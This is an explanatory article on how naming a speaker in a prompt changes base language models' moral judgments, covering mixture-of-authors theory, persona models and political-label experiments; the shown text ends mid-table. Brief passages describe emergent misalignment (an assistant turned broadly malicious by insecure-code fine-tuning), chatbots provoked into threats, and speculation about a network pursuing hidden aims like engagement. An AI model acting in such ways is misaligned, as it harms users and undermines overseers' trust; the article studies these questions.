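# How the Speaker Named in a Prompt Changes the Moral Judgments of Base Language Models

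## What a base model is and how it is given a speaker

A base language model is a neural network that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers make chat products such as ChatGPT by training base models further to act as helpful assistants. A user gives a base model a prompt, which is text for the model to continue, and the moral judgments in its output depend partly on the speaker the prompt presents. For example, the model may generate a judgment that an act is wrong when the prompt names a conservative writer, but that the same act is harmless when the prompt names a liberal one. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

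### Predicting the next word

Chang and Bergen (2023) describe the training procedure in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, with no term for truth, helpfulness or good morals. When the next token is "wrong", for example, the penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave "wrong" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. By 2023 developers were repeating this over about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model.

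A base model therefore continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document. If the prompt is "Is it wrong to lie to a dying friend?", the model may continue with another question, since such questions often appear in lists of essay topics. It may also continue with a forum reply or the first paragraph of an advice column. It continues instructions the same way. "Give your moral opinion in one word" appears in worksheets, so the model is as likely to produce the rest of the worksheet as an opinion.

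To get a verdict from a base model, researchers write a prompt in which the verdict is the natural next word. They can also put a few solved examples before the question, a method known as few-shot prompting. The drawback in moral experiments is that each solved example contains a verdict, which is already a clue about the kind of person who is writing.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on curated demonstrations of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates responses and receives higher rewards for those that people would probably prefer. The result is the Assistant, the character whose replies a post-trained model produces by default. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*,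 describe predictability and consistency as a strong objective of post-training, meaning that the same prompt should get much the same response in one recognisable voice.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on the task of writing a human user's next message in a conversation. They gave the base models the conversation so far in its natural layout, and gave the post-trained models the same conversation with an instruction that began "You are simulating a user". The two kinds of model need different prompts because a base model treats a description of a speaker as evidence about who wrote the page, while a post-trained model treats it as a part that the Assistant must play.

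### One question, four prompts

A persona is a speaker, real or invented, whose traits and values a model can continue text as. Persona conditioning means placing information about the speaker in the prompt and measuring how the output changes. Take an invented example, the question whether it is wrong to leave the family shop for a job with the competitor across the street. A researcher could put it to a base model in any of these forms, each of which breaks off just before the verdict:

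- No speaker: *Leaving your family's shop to work for the competitor across the street is morally*
- An identity label, which is a short phrase that names the speaker's group: *As a conservative, I think that leaving your family's shop to work for the competitor across the street is morally*
- A backstory, which is a longer first-person account of a life: *My grandfather opened the shop in 1951 and we lived in the two rooms above it. I did the accounts from the age of fourteen. My brother went away to university and I stayed, and on the whole I have not been sorry. To my mind, leaving your family's shop to work for the competitor across the street is morally*
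- A line spoken by a character in a story: *Father Anselm folded his napkin. "Leaving your family's shop to work for the competitor across the street," he told the table, "is morally*

Researchers can determine the model's verdict by comparing the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, such as "wrong" and "acceptable". If an answer has several tokens, they multiply the token probabilities. Alternatively, they can let the model generate text and classify the result. Generated text also depends on sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how often less probable words appear.

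A prompt that names no speaker still has one in a sense, because somebody wrote it, in English and with the slightly bookish word "morally". On one view (the mixture over authors), the model's output averages over the kinds of author who could have written it.

An identity label narrows the range of possible speakers in a few words, which is why so many experiments use one. But people who open a sentence with "As a conservative" are people who announce their politics, often in the middle of an argument, so they are not a random sample of conservatives. A label also leaves nearly everything else about the person open. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits massively underspecify an individual, so two runs from the same short description can produce two people whose other traits contradict each other. They do not count this as a model error, since both people fit the description. They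 advise adding each new trait to the prompt as it emerges, or holding the speaker roughly fixed from the start with a long narrative backstory, much longer than the one above. In their own experiments, they used short samples of a particular person's dialogue for the same purpose.

The story prompt also differs in having two speakers, the priest and the author who invented him. An author can give a priest opinions the author finds absurd. The verdict that completes the line is therefore the priest's, and the narrator may undercut it in the next paragraph.

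### The five moral foundations

To tell whether a model's verdicts have moved towards those of a real group, researchers need a description of how groups differ. Most of the work on political labels uses moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues proposed that moral judgment grows out of at least five kinds of concern. Care is about the suffering of others, and fairness is about unequal treatment and people who fail to return what they owe. Loyalty is about standing by one's group, and authority is about respect for rank. Sanctity covers both physical contamination and the violation of things a community holds sacred. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) describes the usual grouping, in which care and fairness are "individualizing" because they locate moral value in the individual, and loyalty, authority and sanctity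 are "binding" because they locate it in the group. Leaving the family shop does little obvious harm and is mostly a matter of loyalty, with some authority if the shop is one's father's. A speaker who gives the binding foundations weight has more reason to condemn it.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, linked moral foundations to American politics in four studies. In the first three, participants rated how relevant various concerns were to moral judgment, judged statements and scenarios, and reacted to offers to trade away something sacred. The fourth counted foundation-related words in sermons. Liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives used all five more equally. On this account, conservatives also care about harm but have more concerns that compete with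 it.

The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Mapping the Moral Domain*. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, all answered on a six-point scale. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to a moral decision, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history". Large human samples have answered the questionnaire, which makes it convenient for comparing models with people. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) describes a revised version, the MFQ-2, which has 36 items and six dimensions, with equality and proportionality replacing fairness. Scores from the two versions therefore do not correspond one to one.

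Critics have criticized both the theory and the questionnaire. In the 2011 sample of 34,476 people, the five-factor model scored only 0.824 on a fit index where researchers want 0.95, and Zakharin and Bates got a good fit only with seven foundations and additional factors. They also report that a meta-analysis, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), found correlations close to zero between the foundations and politics in Black samples, and that other researchers believe political attitudes shape the scores rather than the reverse. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and conservatives see different victims*, instead trace moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. In their twelve studies, these assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

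The dispute over causes matters little for language models, which learn whatever association between politics and morals their training text contains. The size of the moral difference between human liberals and conservatives matters a great deal, and it depends on how it is measured. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, showed nearly 4,000 British and American respondents pairs of concrete wrongs, drawn from 74 short descriptions, and asked which was worse. The rankings correlated strongly even between people at opposite political extremes. When Americans compared the questionnaire's abstract items in the same way, the correlations were much lower. So a base model whose liberal and conservative personas nearly agree may be quite accurate if they are judging concrete acts, but would be failing if they are answering the questionnaire.

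Studies that count moral words have a related problem. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave a model a scenario, a label ("liberal" or "conservative") and a stance that the act was moral or immoral, and the model supplied only the reasons. Simmons used word lists to measure which foundations the reasons drew on, then checked whether they shifted in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts. But in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, Frimer (2019) had already repeated the sermon study and extended it to politics, the media and organizations, and found effects that were on average 38 times smaller than the original. In the pooled data, conservatives used slightly fewer loyalty words than liberals, and the two groups did not differ reliably in words for harm or fairness. A model that produces many more loyalty words under a conservative label would match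 the theory but, on Frimer's figures, misrepresent how conservatives use language.

### Which models are base models

Many researchers use "base" for whatever model they started from, even if it is not a base model in the sense above. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different personas, before and after fine-tuning them on insecure code. They define "base" as the model before their own fine-tuning, and their base models include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already post-trained as assistants. The definition is clear and suits their purpose, but a reader who saw only the charts could take the "base" bars for evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

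The name GPT-3 is similarly ambiguous in older work. OpenAI released the original model, davinci, in 2020 and later sold fine-tuned descendants under very similar names. Chang and Bergen warn that the GPT-3 results in their survey may come from instruction-tuned versions, meaning versions with supervised fine-tuning. Three of the four models that Simmons lists as GPT-3 also had supervised fine-tuning, so of his three model families, only Meta's OPT had no training beyond pretraining. The models that recur in this literature are classified below.

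| Models | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | None |
| davinci, the original GPT-3 (OpenAI) | None |
| OPT (Meta) | None |
| Base releases of Llama (Meta), Mistral (Mistral AI), Qwen (Alibaba) and OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | None |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuning that included reinforcement learning |
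| Chat or "Instruct" releases of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo; ChatGPT, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Supervised fine-tuning, usually followed by training on human preferences |

A model's family name doesn't show whether it is a base model, since Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo all include both base and post-trained versions. The most helpful studies run both versions of one model, as Kang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, because any difference between the two comes from post-training. When a study runs only one version, the prompts often show which kind it is. Costa and Vicente, in a separate test of one model's internal activations, used prompts that open with "You are roleplaying as the following persona", which makes sense as an instruction to an assistant but is an odd way to begin a document.

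Changing the speaker in a prompt can change the moral verdict of a model that has had no training after pretraining. Has the model learned many human moral outlooks, one of which the prompt brings out, or does it have a single set of values and change only its manner of speaking? And what determines which outlook appears, especially when the prompt gives almost no clue about who is speaking?

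## Why predicting many authors' text should produce many moral outlooks

Millions of people who disagree about morals wrote the text that base models are trained on. Training penalizes a model whenever it predicts one author's words in the middle of another author's page, so the model should learn many moral outlooks. Between 2022 and 2026, several writers developed this observation into a quantitative theory of what a base model is.

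### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the argument with a small example, an imagined encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who includes only what they believe. The text doesn't state the author's type.

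Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small network on them alone, so it was a tiny base model. When he sampled new articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned to keep to one author's beliefs throughout an article. If it had chosen each proposition independently, nearly all its articles would have mixed A and B beliefs, as O-types do. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

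Andreas argues that it makes no sense to ask whether this network as a whole believes the A propositions, because its samples contradict one another. In his view, only the authors it models in a particular context have beliefs. By the same reasoning, it makes no sense to ask whether a base model disapproves of leaving the family shop unless the context makes clear who is speaking.

Andreas treats real training text as the product of a similar process, in which people with various beliefs and desires form an intention to communicate and then write. The corpus contains only the writing, but the writing carries clues to those beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a page begins by naming the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes that they are, yet a network that predicts the next words well needs some information about what else such a person would believe. Andreas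 also points out that a model has no speaker in place at the start of a text, and that information about the speaker builds up word by word. If a base model with no speaker in its prompt happens to generate the verdict "wrong", that word becomes a clue about the author, and the model predicts the next sentence as the writing of a narrower group of people.

Andreas also describes experiments on real text, but this evidence is less complete than his toy experiment. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit then predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value made the generated reviews favourable or hostile. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked several models questions that have popular but false answers. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful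 "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither prompt contained anything about the questions. Andreas does not say whether the models behind these percentages had any fine-tuning. His own sample texts come from the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and one of them shows how incomplete the inference of an author can be. Its narrator claims never to have eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but also to have eaten it throughout childhood because she always made it. Andreas concludes that models of that time represented only limited parts of an author's beliefs and goals, and he notes that all the experiments were in English.

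### Characters without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) puts the same idea in terms of theatre and applies it explicitly to base models. A developer can turn a base model into a rudimentary chatbot by opening the prompt with a short script in which a helpful character answers questions. The model then continues the script in that character's voice. A human actor studies a part before playing it, but a base model has only the text so far, which many different characters could have produced. Shanahan and colleagues therefore prefer the vocabulary of a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. They call the network, together with the procedure that samples words from it, a simulator, and the characters it generates simulacra. At any point in a text, the simulator holds a "superposition of simulacra", which is a probability distribution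 over all the characters who fit the text so far.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The chatbot answers consistently, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. Their example is ChatGPT, a post-trained model, but the reasoning applies to any model that generates text word by word. Similarly, a base model might generate "wrong" for leaving the family shop and then continue with the speaker's reason. That reason might be a promise to a dying grandfather on one run and a religious duty to one's parents on another.

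Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". On their view, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have found a threatening character that the corpus made available, not a hidden entity with its own agenda. The simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals. This is the strongest statement of the many-outlooks position in the literature, and it rests on an argument about how such models work. They report no experiment that tests it, and they decline to say whether the network represents its characters explicitly.

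In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea to post-trained models. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and do not claim that the underlying view is original. They show a story completion by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and he writes a lukewarm one because he wants the job himself. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda does not know, and how the story's implied author is using them both.

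*The Persona Selection Model* formally describes pretraining as teaching a distribution over personas, which post-training then updates. Each training example counts as evidence about the Assistant, raising the weight of personas who would have given the rewarded response and lowering the weight of others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation also affects which version of the Assistant appears. Marks and colleagues use this model to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code makes an assistant broadly malicious. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts, or that a post-trained model always stays in character or portrays characters accurately.

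Much of the evidence for the theory consists of known results that it explains afterwards, which is weak support. If training on insecure code had left the Assistant's character intact, a defender could have explained that too, by saying that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. A theory of this kind needs predictions that could fail, and the mathematics helps in making them.

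### The average over hidden authors

Kang and colleagues, whose comparison of base and post-trained models appeared above, write the idea as an equation:

$$p^{*}(u \mid c) = \int p^{*}(u \mid c, z)\; p^{*}(z \mid c)\; dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is a possible continuation, and $z$ is the author's hidden state, meaning the beliefs, emotions and goals that are not written in the text. $p^{*}(z \mid c)$ is the probability of each author state given the text so far, and $p^{*}(u \mid c, z)$ is the probability that an author in that state would continue with $u$. Multiplying the two and summing the products over all author states gives the probability of the continuation. The asterisk marks the true distribution of human writing.

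The equation holds for any text whose authors differ, and the training penalty connects it to neural networks. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies and is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose that in some context 59 out of 100 authors write "wrong" and 41 write "acceptable". A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.59 has an average penalty of about 0.68. A model that matches only the strictest authors and gives "wrong" 0.9 has an average penalty of about 1.01. Training therefore pushes the model away from probabilities more extreme than the frequencies in the corpus. Kang and colleagues say that the model's distribution approaches the human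 one in an idealized limit, with representative data and fully converged training.

An invented example shows how this affects moral verdicts. Suppose that only three kinds of author write about leaving the family shop to work for a competitor. Half of these authors write parish newsletters, 30% write advice columns, and 20% write careers blogs. These shares are the prior, the weight each kind of author has before the prompt gives any clue about the author.

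| Kind of author | Prior | Probability of writing "wrong" | Probability of mentioning the salary | Weight once the text mentions the salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parish newsletter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.185 |
| Advice column | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.222 |
| Careers blog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.593 |

With no clue about the author, the probability of "wrong" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the sentence before the verdict mentions the competitor's salary, multiplying each prior by the probability that such an author would mention it gives 0.05, 0.06 and 0.16, and dividing these by their sum, 0.27, gives the weights in the last column. The probability of "wrong" falls to 0.31 only because careers bloggers mention salaries more often. The three authors' views are the same as before, and the salary is no argument for or against leaving. On this account, the outlook that appears depends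 on how common each kind of author is in the training text and how much more often that kind of author produces the words in the prompt.

All three authors would condemn emptying the till on the way out. If they call it wrong with probability 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the model's probability of calling it wrong is 0.983 before the text mentions the salary and 0.976 after. The weights shift exactly as much as in the previous example, but the probability barely changes because the authors agree.

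Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, write the same integral for post-trained models and call its two factors persona selection and persona realisation. The distinction is useful for base models too. A model can give too much weight to parish newsletters, or it can weight them correctly but predict their content poorly. Both errors change the verdict, and a researcher cannot tell from the verdict alone which one occurred.

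### Where the idealisation fails

The limit assumes a representative corpus, but real corpora come from whoever happened to write online. Kang and colleagues describe these corpora as large, poorly characterized and biased in their own ways, and do not settle which groups the mixture overrepresents. A group that makes up a tenth of a country but rarely writes in public will have much less than a tenth of the weight in the model's prior over moral views, so a prompt that names no speaker will bring out the group's views less often than a survey would.

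Training also stops short of the limit, and Andreas gives reasons to expect this. Nobody labels the author states for the network, so it has to discover them from text alone. Models trained to discover other hidden structure this way, such as grammar, often settle on the wrong structure.

A persona may also have traits that no real speaker has. Kang and colleagues report that models struggle to "unknow" things, so a persona with little schooling makes fewer mistakes than a real person with little schooling would. They also find that personality traits are more strongly correlated in simulated people than in real ones. They attribute this to the training text, which often shows the words a type of person typically uses, less often includes that person describing one of their own traits, and very rarely shows how two self-described traits go together. If moral opinions behave like personality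 traits, a conservative persona will be more uniformly conservative than real conservatives are. Kang and colleagues also warn that base models may lose track of a person's internal state over long contexts, so a speaker who is strict on page one may have softened by page ten for no reason in the text.

Finally, the corpus records what people say, and people condemn acts they go on to commit. Kang and colleagues caution that asking a simulated person about future actions yields intentions, which real people often don't carry out. A base model that matched the corpus perfectly would therefore reproduce the moral judgments people write down more accurately than the standards they live by.

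### Three hypotheses that predict the same shift

Despite these flaws, the theory predicts that changing the speaker will change the verdict, and many experiments in the next sections find that it does. Unfortunately, at least three different accounts of a base model predict the same result.

- A mixture with no privileged member. The model has learned many outlooks, and the context decides how much weight each one carries. None of them is the model's own.
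- A single latent value system that can also imitate others. One set of moral values underlies the model's verdicts, and the model departs from it to predict speakers who hold different values.
- A mixture with a common core. The model has learned many outlooks, but on a large class of acts nearly all of them agree, so changing the speaker changes only the verdicts outside that class.

People with firm values often imitate their opponents. A pacifist novelist can write a convincing speech for a general, and a debating student can argue for a tax she would vote against. So a change in the verdict after "As a conservative" is equally compatible with a model that has its own values and imitates others well, and with both kinds of mixture.

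The training penalty depends only on the network's output probabilities, so it does not determine whether the network has a default moral outlook. A network could store one outlook in detail and every other outlook as a set of corrections to it. If the corrections were accurate, this network would have the same penalty as one with no default outlook, and researchers could tell the two apart only by measuring inside the network. Imperfect corrections would leave traces in the network's moral judgments, which researchers can look for.

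Blumenau and Lauderdale found that people at opposite political extremes rank concrete wrongs in much the same order. A model that learned a perfect mixture of these people's writing would therefore have a common core of moral judgments, simply because the people share one. That core would still consist of authors' opinions, and enough text in the prompt could override it. Suppose that one author in a thousand approves of stealing from a till, and that a prompt contains a cue a hundred times more probable from such an author than from the rest. The cue raises that author's weight in the mixture from 0.1% to about 9%, so "wrong" remains by far the more probable verdict. A long passage from a thief's memoir, with many such cues, could reverse the verdict.

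### Tests that separate them

One test is to put two questions in the same document, with no speaker named. The first could be about leaving the shop and the second about selling it to a developer while one's father is alive, supposing the three authors judge both acts with the same probabilities. If a single author answers both questions, the probability of two "wrong" verdicts is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.455. If the answers were independent, it would be 0.59² = 0.348. The difference arises because the first "wrong" makes the parish newsletter more probable as the source, which raises the probability of a second "wrong" from 0.59 to 0.77.

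A single undecided speaker who leans towards "wrong" each time would be expected to give independent answers. Such a speaker also answers "wrong" with probability 0.59 on any one question, so distinguishing a divided population from a wavering individual requires pairs of answers. Andreas's encyclopedia passed a version of this test, since each article kept to one author's beliefs. If simulated people have more uniform opinions than real ones, a base model's answers will be more strongly correlated than people's, so researchers also need pairs of answers from human respondents for comparison.

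Copying can produce the same pattern. Models tend to continue patterns in the text, which is why few-shot prompting works, so a first verdict of "wrong" may make a second more likely simply by repetition. A researcher can separate the two effects by choosing a second question to which the authors more likely to answer "wrong" the first time are less likely to do so. Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to hire a nephew over a better-qualified stranger, and the newsletter, the advice column and the careers blog answer "wrong" with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The mixture then gives two "wrong" verdicts a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for independent answers. Copying would push the figure above 0.21. Rewording the second question so that the same opinion calls for a different word is a simpler check, but a weaker one, since a model can also copy a general tone of disapproval.

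Even a clean correlation doesn't rule out that the model has its own values, because such a model might still play a different character in each document and answer consistently within each one. To detect such values, researchers need to look at how the model plays characters who don't share them.

Marks and colleagues illustrate what to look for with an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. An actor who lets his own views into his roles distorts them all in the same direction. Suppose a model's own probability of "wrong" is 0.8, and that its answer for any speaker is a weighted average, one quarter its own view and three quarters the speaker's. Speakers whose real probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 would then come out at 0.875, 0.5 and 0.275. All three move towards 0.8, and the speaker who disagrees most with the model moves furthest. Comparing the model's answers with those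 of the matching human groups would show a shift towards the same point for every speaker.

But a mixture can also fall short of the human figure if the prompt gives too little information about the speaker. One mention of the salary lowered the verdict only to 0.31, well above the careers blogger's 0.1, because advice columnists and newsletter writers kept some of the weight. Adding a second cue of the same strength lowers it to 0.15, and a third lowers it to 0.11. Under the leaking model, the careers blogger's verdict would stay near 0.275 however much evidence the prompt contained. In practice, a base model may lose track of the speaker over a very long prompt, so this test works best at moderate lengths. Another check is to change the genre or language. A mixture's verdict is pulled towards the average of whoever writes that kind of text, so that average should move when the kind of text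 changes, while a value system inside the model should stay where it is.

The remaining test looks at the spread of answers when the prompt names no speaker. A researcher samples several hundred documents from the same opening, each with answers to a dozen moral questions. If the model has learned a mixture of moral outlooks, the documents should differ in an organised way, with some strict throughout and others lenient throughout. If it has a single value system of its own, their answers should be nearly the same, with only random variation. If the outlooks share a common core, the documents should agree on the core questions and differ on others. A wide spread is better evidence than a narrow one, because a mixture dominated by one kind of author also produces a narrow spread. For example, if 95 of every 100 people who use "morally" in such an opening write parish newsletters, the documents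 will resemble one another even if the model has no values of its own.

### What Anthropic's account leaves open

Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views about where an assistant's goals come from. At one end is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network is itself an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims, so every goal belongs to a character. Between the two is a router, a simple mechanism from post-training that selects among personas and can pursue an aim that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged. They also consider views in which a human-like actor plays the Assistant, or the Assistant is a character in a story whose plot takes it somewhere it did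 not intend to go. They think their observations give little evidence for choosing among these views. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that models may become less like personas as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

These doubts mostly concern post-trained models. For base models, Marks and colleagues adopt the usual view that the network predicts text and has no agency of its own. In a footnote, they mention the opposite view, that a pretrained network is already an agent using its predictions for its own ends, and set it aside as extreme. A base model could have a single latent value system without being an agent, but that possibility raises the same question of whether something in the model favours one outcome over another regardless of who is speaking.

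They ran one experiment that bears on this question. They wrote a user message that promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip and stops just before the result. One task was among those the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as a dice problem, and the other was among those it least prefers, such as writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Pairing five tasks of each kind and swapping heads and tails gave 50 versions. In the version they print, the post-trained model gave an 88% probability to the coin result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other, even though the text was the user's, not the Assistant's. Across the 50 versions, the base model for Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about 50%.

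The base model showed no pull towards the harmless outcome, while its post-trained version showed a strong one in the same setting. That fits a mixture of authors in which none is privileged, since an author who reports a coin flip has no reason to prefer heads. However, the result covers only one model family and tasks that the post-trained version likes or dislikes. It also doesn't involve moral judgments, so a base model could have no preference about how a coin lands and still pull every speaker's opinion of adultery towards the same view.

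## Experiments with political labels

If a base model's output averages over many kinds of author, naming the author's politics should change its moral content. Political labels are convenient for testing this because moral foundations theory predicts that a liberal label will shift the output towards care and fairness, and a conservative label towards the binding foundations. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran several versions of this test, measuring the reasons a model gave, its answers to a questionnaire, or the tone of its tweets. The clearest effects came from models with some post-training, so the results are weaker evidence about base models than they seem.

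### Reasons for a verdict that the prompt supplies

Simmons built his prompts from 3,000 short scenarios. He took 2,000 from Moral Stories, a dataset in which a character does something moral or immoral, and 1,000 from ETHICS, where crowd workers wrote scenarios of one or two sentences. Each prompt gave the scenario, named the speaker ("As a liberal" or "As a conservative"), and then added "here are the moral arguments for why this is an immoral thing to do" or the same line with "a moral thing". This made four prompts per scenario and 12,000 in all. Each model continued each prompt once, for at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The temperature was zero, so the model always produced its most probable next token.

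Simmons scored the completions with three dictionaries of moral words. Two of them, with 324 word stems and 2,014 words, assign words to foundations. The third has 3,270 words and gives each one a weight for every foundation, based on annotated news articles. He ignored whether a word was positive or negative, so words for cruelty and words for kindness both counted towards care. The share of foundation $f$ in a completion is

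$$P^{d}(f \mid s, r, i) \approx \frac{w_{df}}{\sum_{f'} w_{df'}}$$

where $w_{df}$ is the completion's score for that foundation in dictionary $d$, and $s$, $r$ and $i$ are the scenario, the stance and the identity label. The effect of the label is the difference between two completions that share everything else:

$$\Delta P^{d}(f \mid s, r) = P^{d}(f \mid s, r, \text{liberal}) - P^{d}(f \mid s, r, \text{conservative})$$

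Simmons averaged this difference over all scenarios and both stances. Suppose that, for a scenario about leaving the family shop, the liberal completion contains three care words and one loyalty word, while the conservative one contains one care word and three loyalty words. The difference is then +0.5 for care and −0.5 for loyalty. A fifty-word completion contains few moral words, so results from single pairs vary widely and only the averages mean much.

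The five shares add up to one, so the five effects add up to zero whenever both completions contain at least one listed word. A rise in one foundation's share therefore means a fall in at least one other. The effects also don't measure the total number of moral words. If the conservative label doubled the number of moral words in every foundation, all five effects would be zero.

The main test used OPT-30B, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It produced one average effect for each combination of model, moral foundation (five) and dictionary (three), 60 in total. Of these, 49 were in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts, and the 11 in the opposite direction were all smaller than one percentage point. Because the effects within a model constrain one another, this is weaker evidence than 49 successes in 60 independent trials.

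The predicted shifts were often small too. In another test, with five prompt templates, the liberal label lowered the share of sanctity words by only one to two percentage points on the second dictionary. The shares of care and authority words moved in the predicted direction with every template and dictionary. The result for loyalty depended on the dictionary, and on one of the three, the liberal label led to more loyalty words with all five templates. This contradicts the theory but may still match how people speak, since Frimer found that conservatives use slightly fewer loyalty words than liberals.

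Simmons then asked whether larger models shift more. For each model he added up the five effects, counting each as positive if it went in the predicted direction. Before this change of signs the effects add up to zero, so the total is twice the share of moral words that the liberal label moves from the binding foundations to care and fairness. The total's correlation with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) was 0.69 across five OPT models, 0.23 across four GPT-3 models and 0.84 across the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models together.

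These correlations are limited evidence. With five models, a correlation of 0.69 or stronger would arise by chance about one time in five. The 0.84 correlation also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training. Text-davinci-001 and the two GPT-3.5 models all have 175 billion parameters, but the GPT-3.5 models shifted more. Simmons points out that the GPT-3.5 models had additional fine-tuning and computer code in their pretraining text.

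One of the study's larger limits is that the prompt supplies the verdict, so the results show that the label changes the reasons, but not whether it would change the verdict. For example, a conservative and a liberal can both condemn leaving the family shop, the conservative because it betrays the family and the liberal because it leaves an elderly father without help.

The other limit is that OPT-30B was the only base model among the four. It contributed 15 of the 60 effects, and the 11 exceptions are a total for all four models. The label does have some effect on base models, since sanctity shifted in the predicted direction in every OPT model with at least 6.7 billion parameters. Across the OPT family, fairness shifted most under the liberal label and sanctity most under the conservative one. The GPT-3 models, most of them fine-tuned, shifted less than the OPT models, and the GPT-3.5 models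 shifted most. Post-training therefore did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Questionnaire scores under a political prompt

A questionnaire lets the model choose its own answer, which Simmons's design does not. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four GPT-3 engines (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3) and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times, took the most common answer, and averaged these answers into a score from 0 to 5 for each foundation. Each prompt included one solved example, "The sky is blue", and the researchers varied its rating to avoid biasing the results.

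None of these models appears to be a base model. The PaLM version had further training on tasks phrased as instructions. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) identifies the GPT-3 engines as text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which all had post-training. Abdulhai and colleagues left out the smallest engine, Ada, because its answers were often unrelated to the questions. If this was text-ada-001, it was the only engine in that series that Simmons lists without fine-tuning.

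Abdulhai and colleagues measured the distance between a model and a human group by adding up the absolute differences between the model's score and the group's average score on each of the five foundations. With no political prompt, DaVinci2 was closest to the self-described conservatives in a sample of 1,613 anonymous internet users. The researchers then told DaVinci2 "You are politically liberal", or moderate, or conservative. The table gives its distance from the three political groups in that sample.

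| Political prompt given to DaVinci2 | Distance from liberals | Distance from moderates | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
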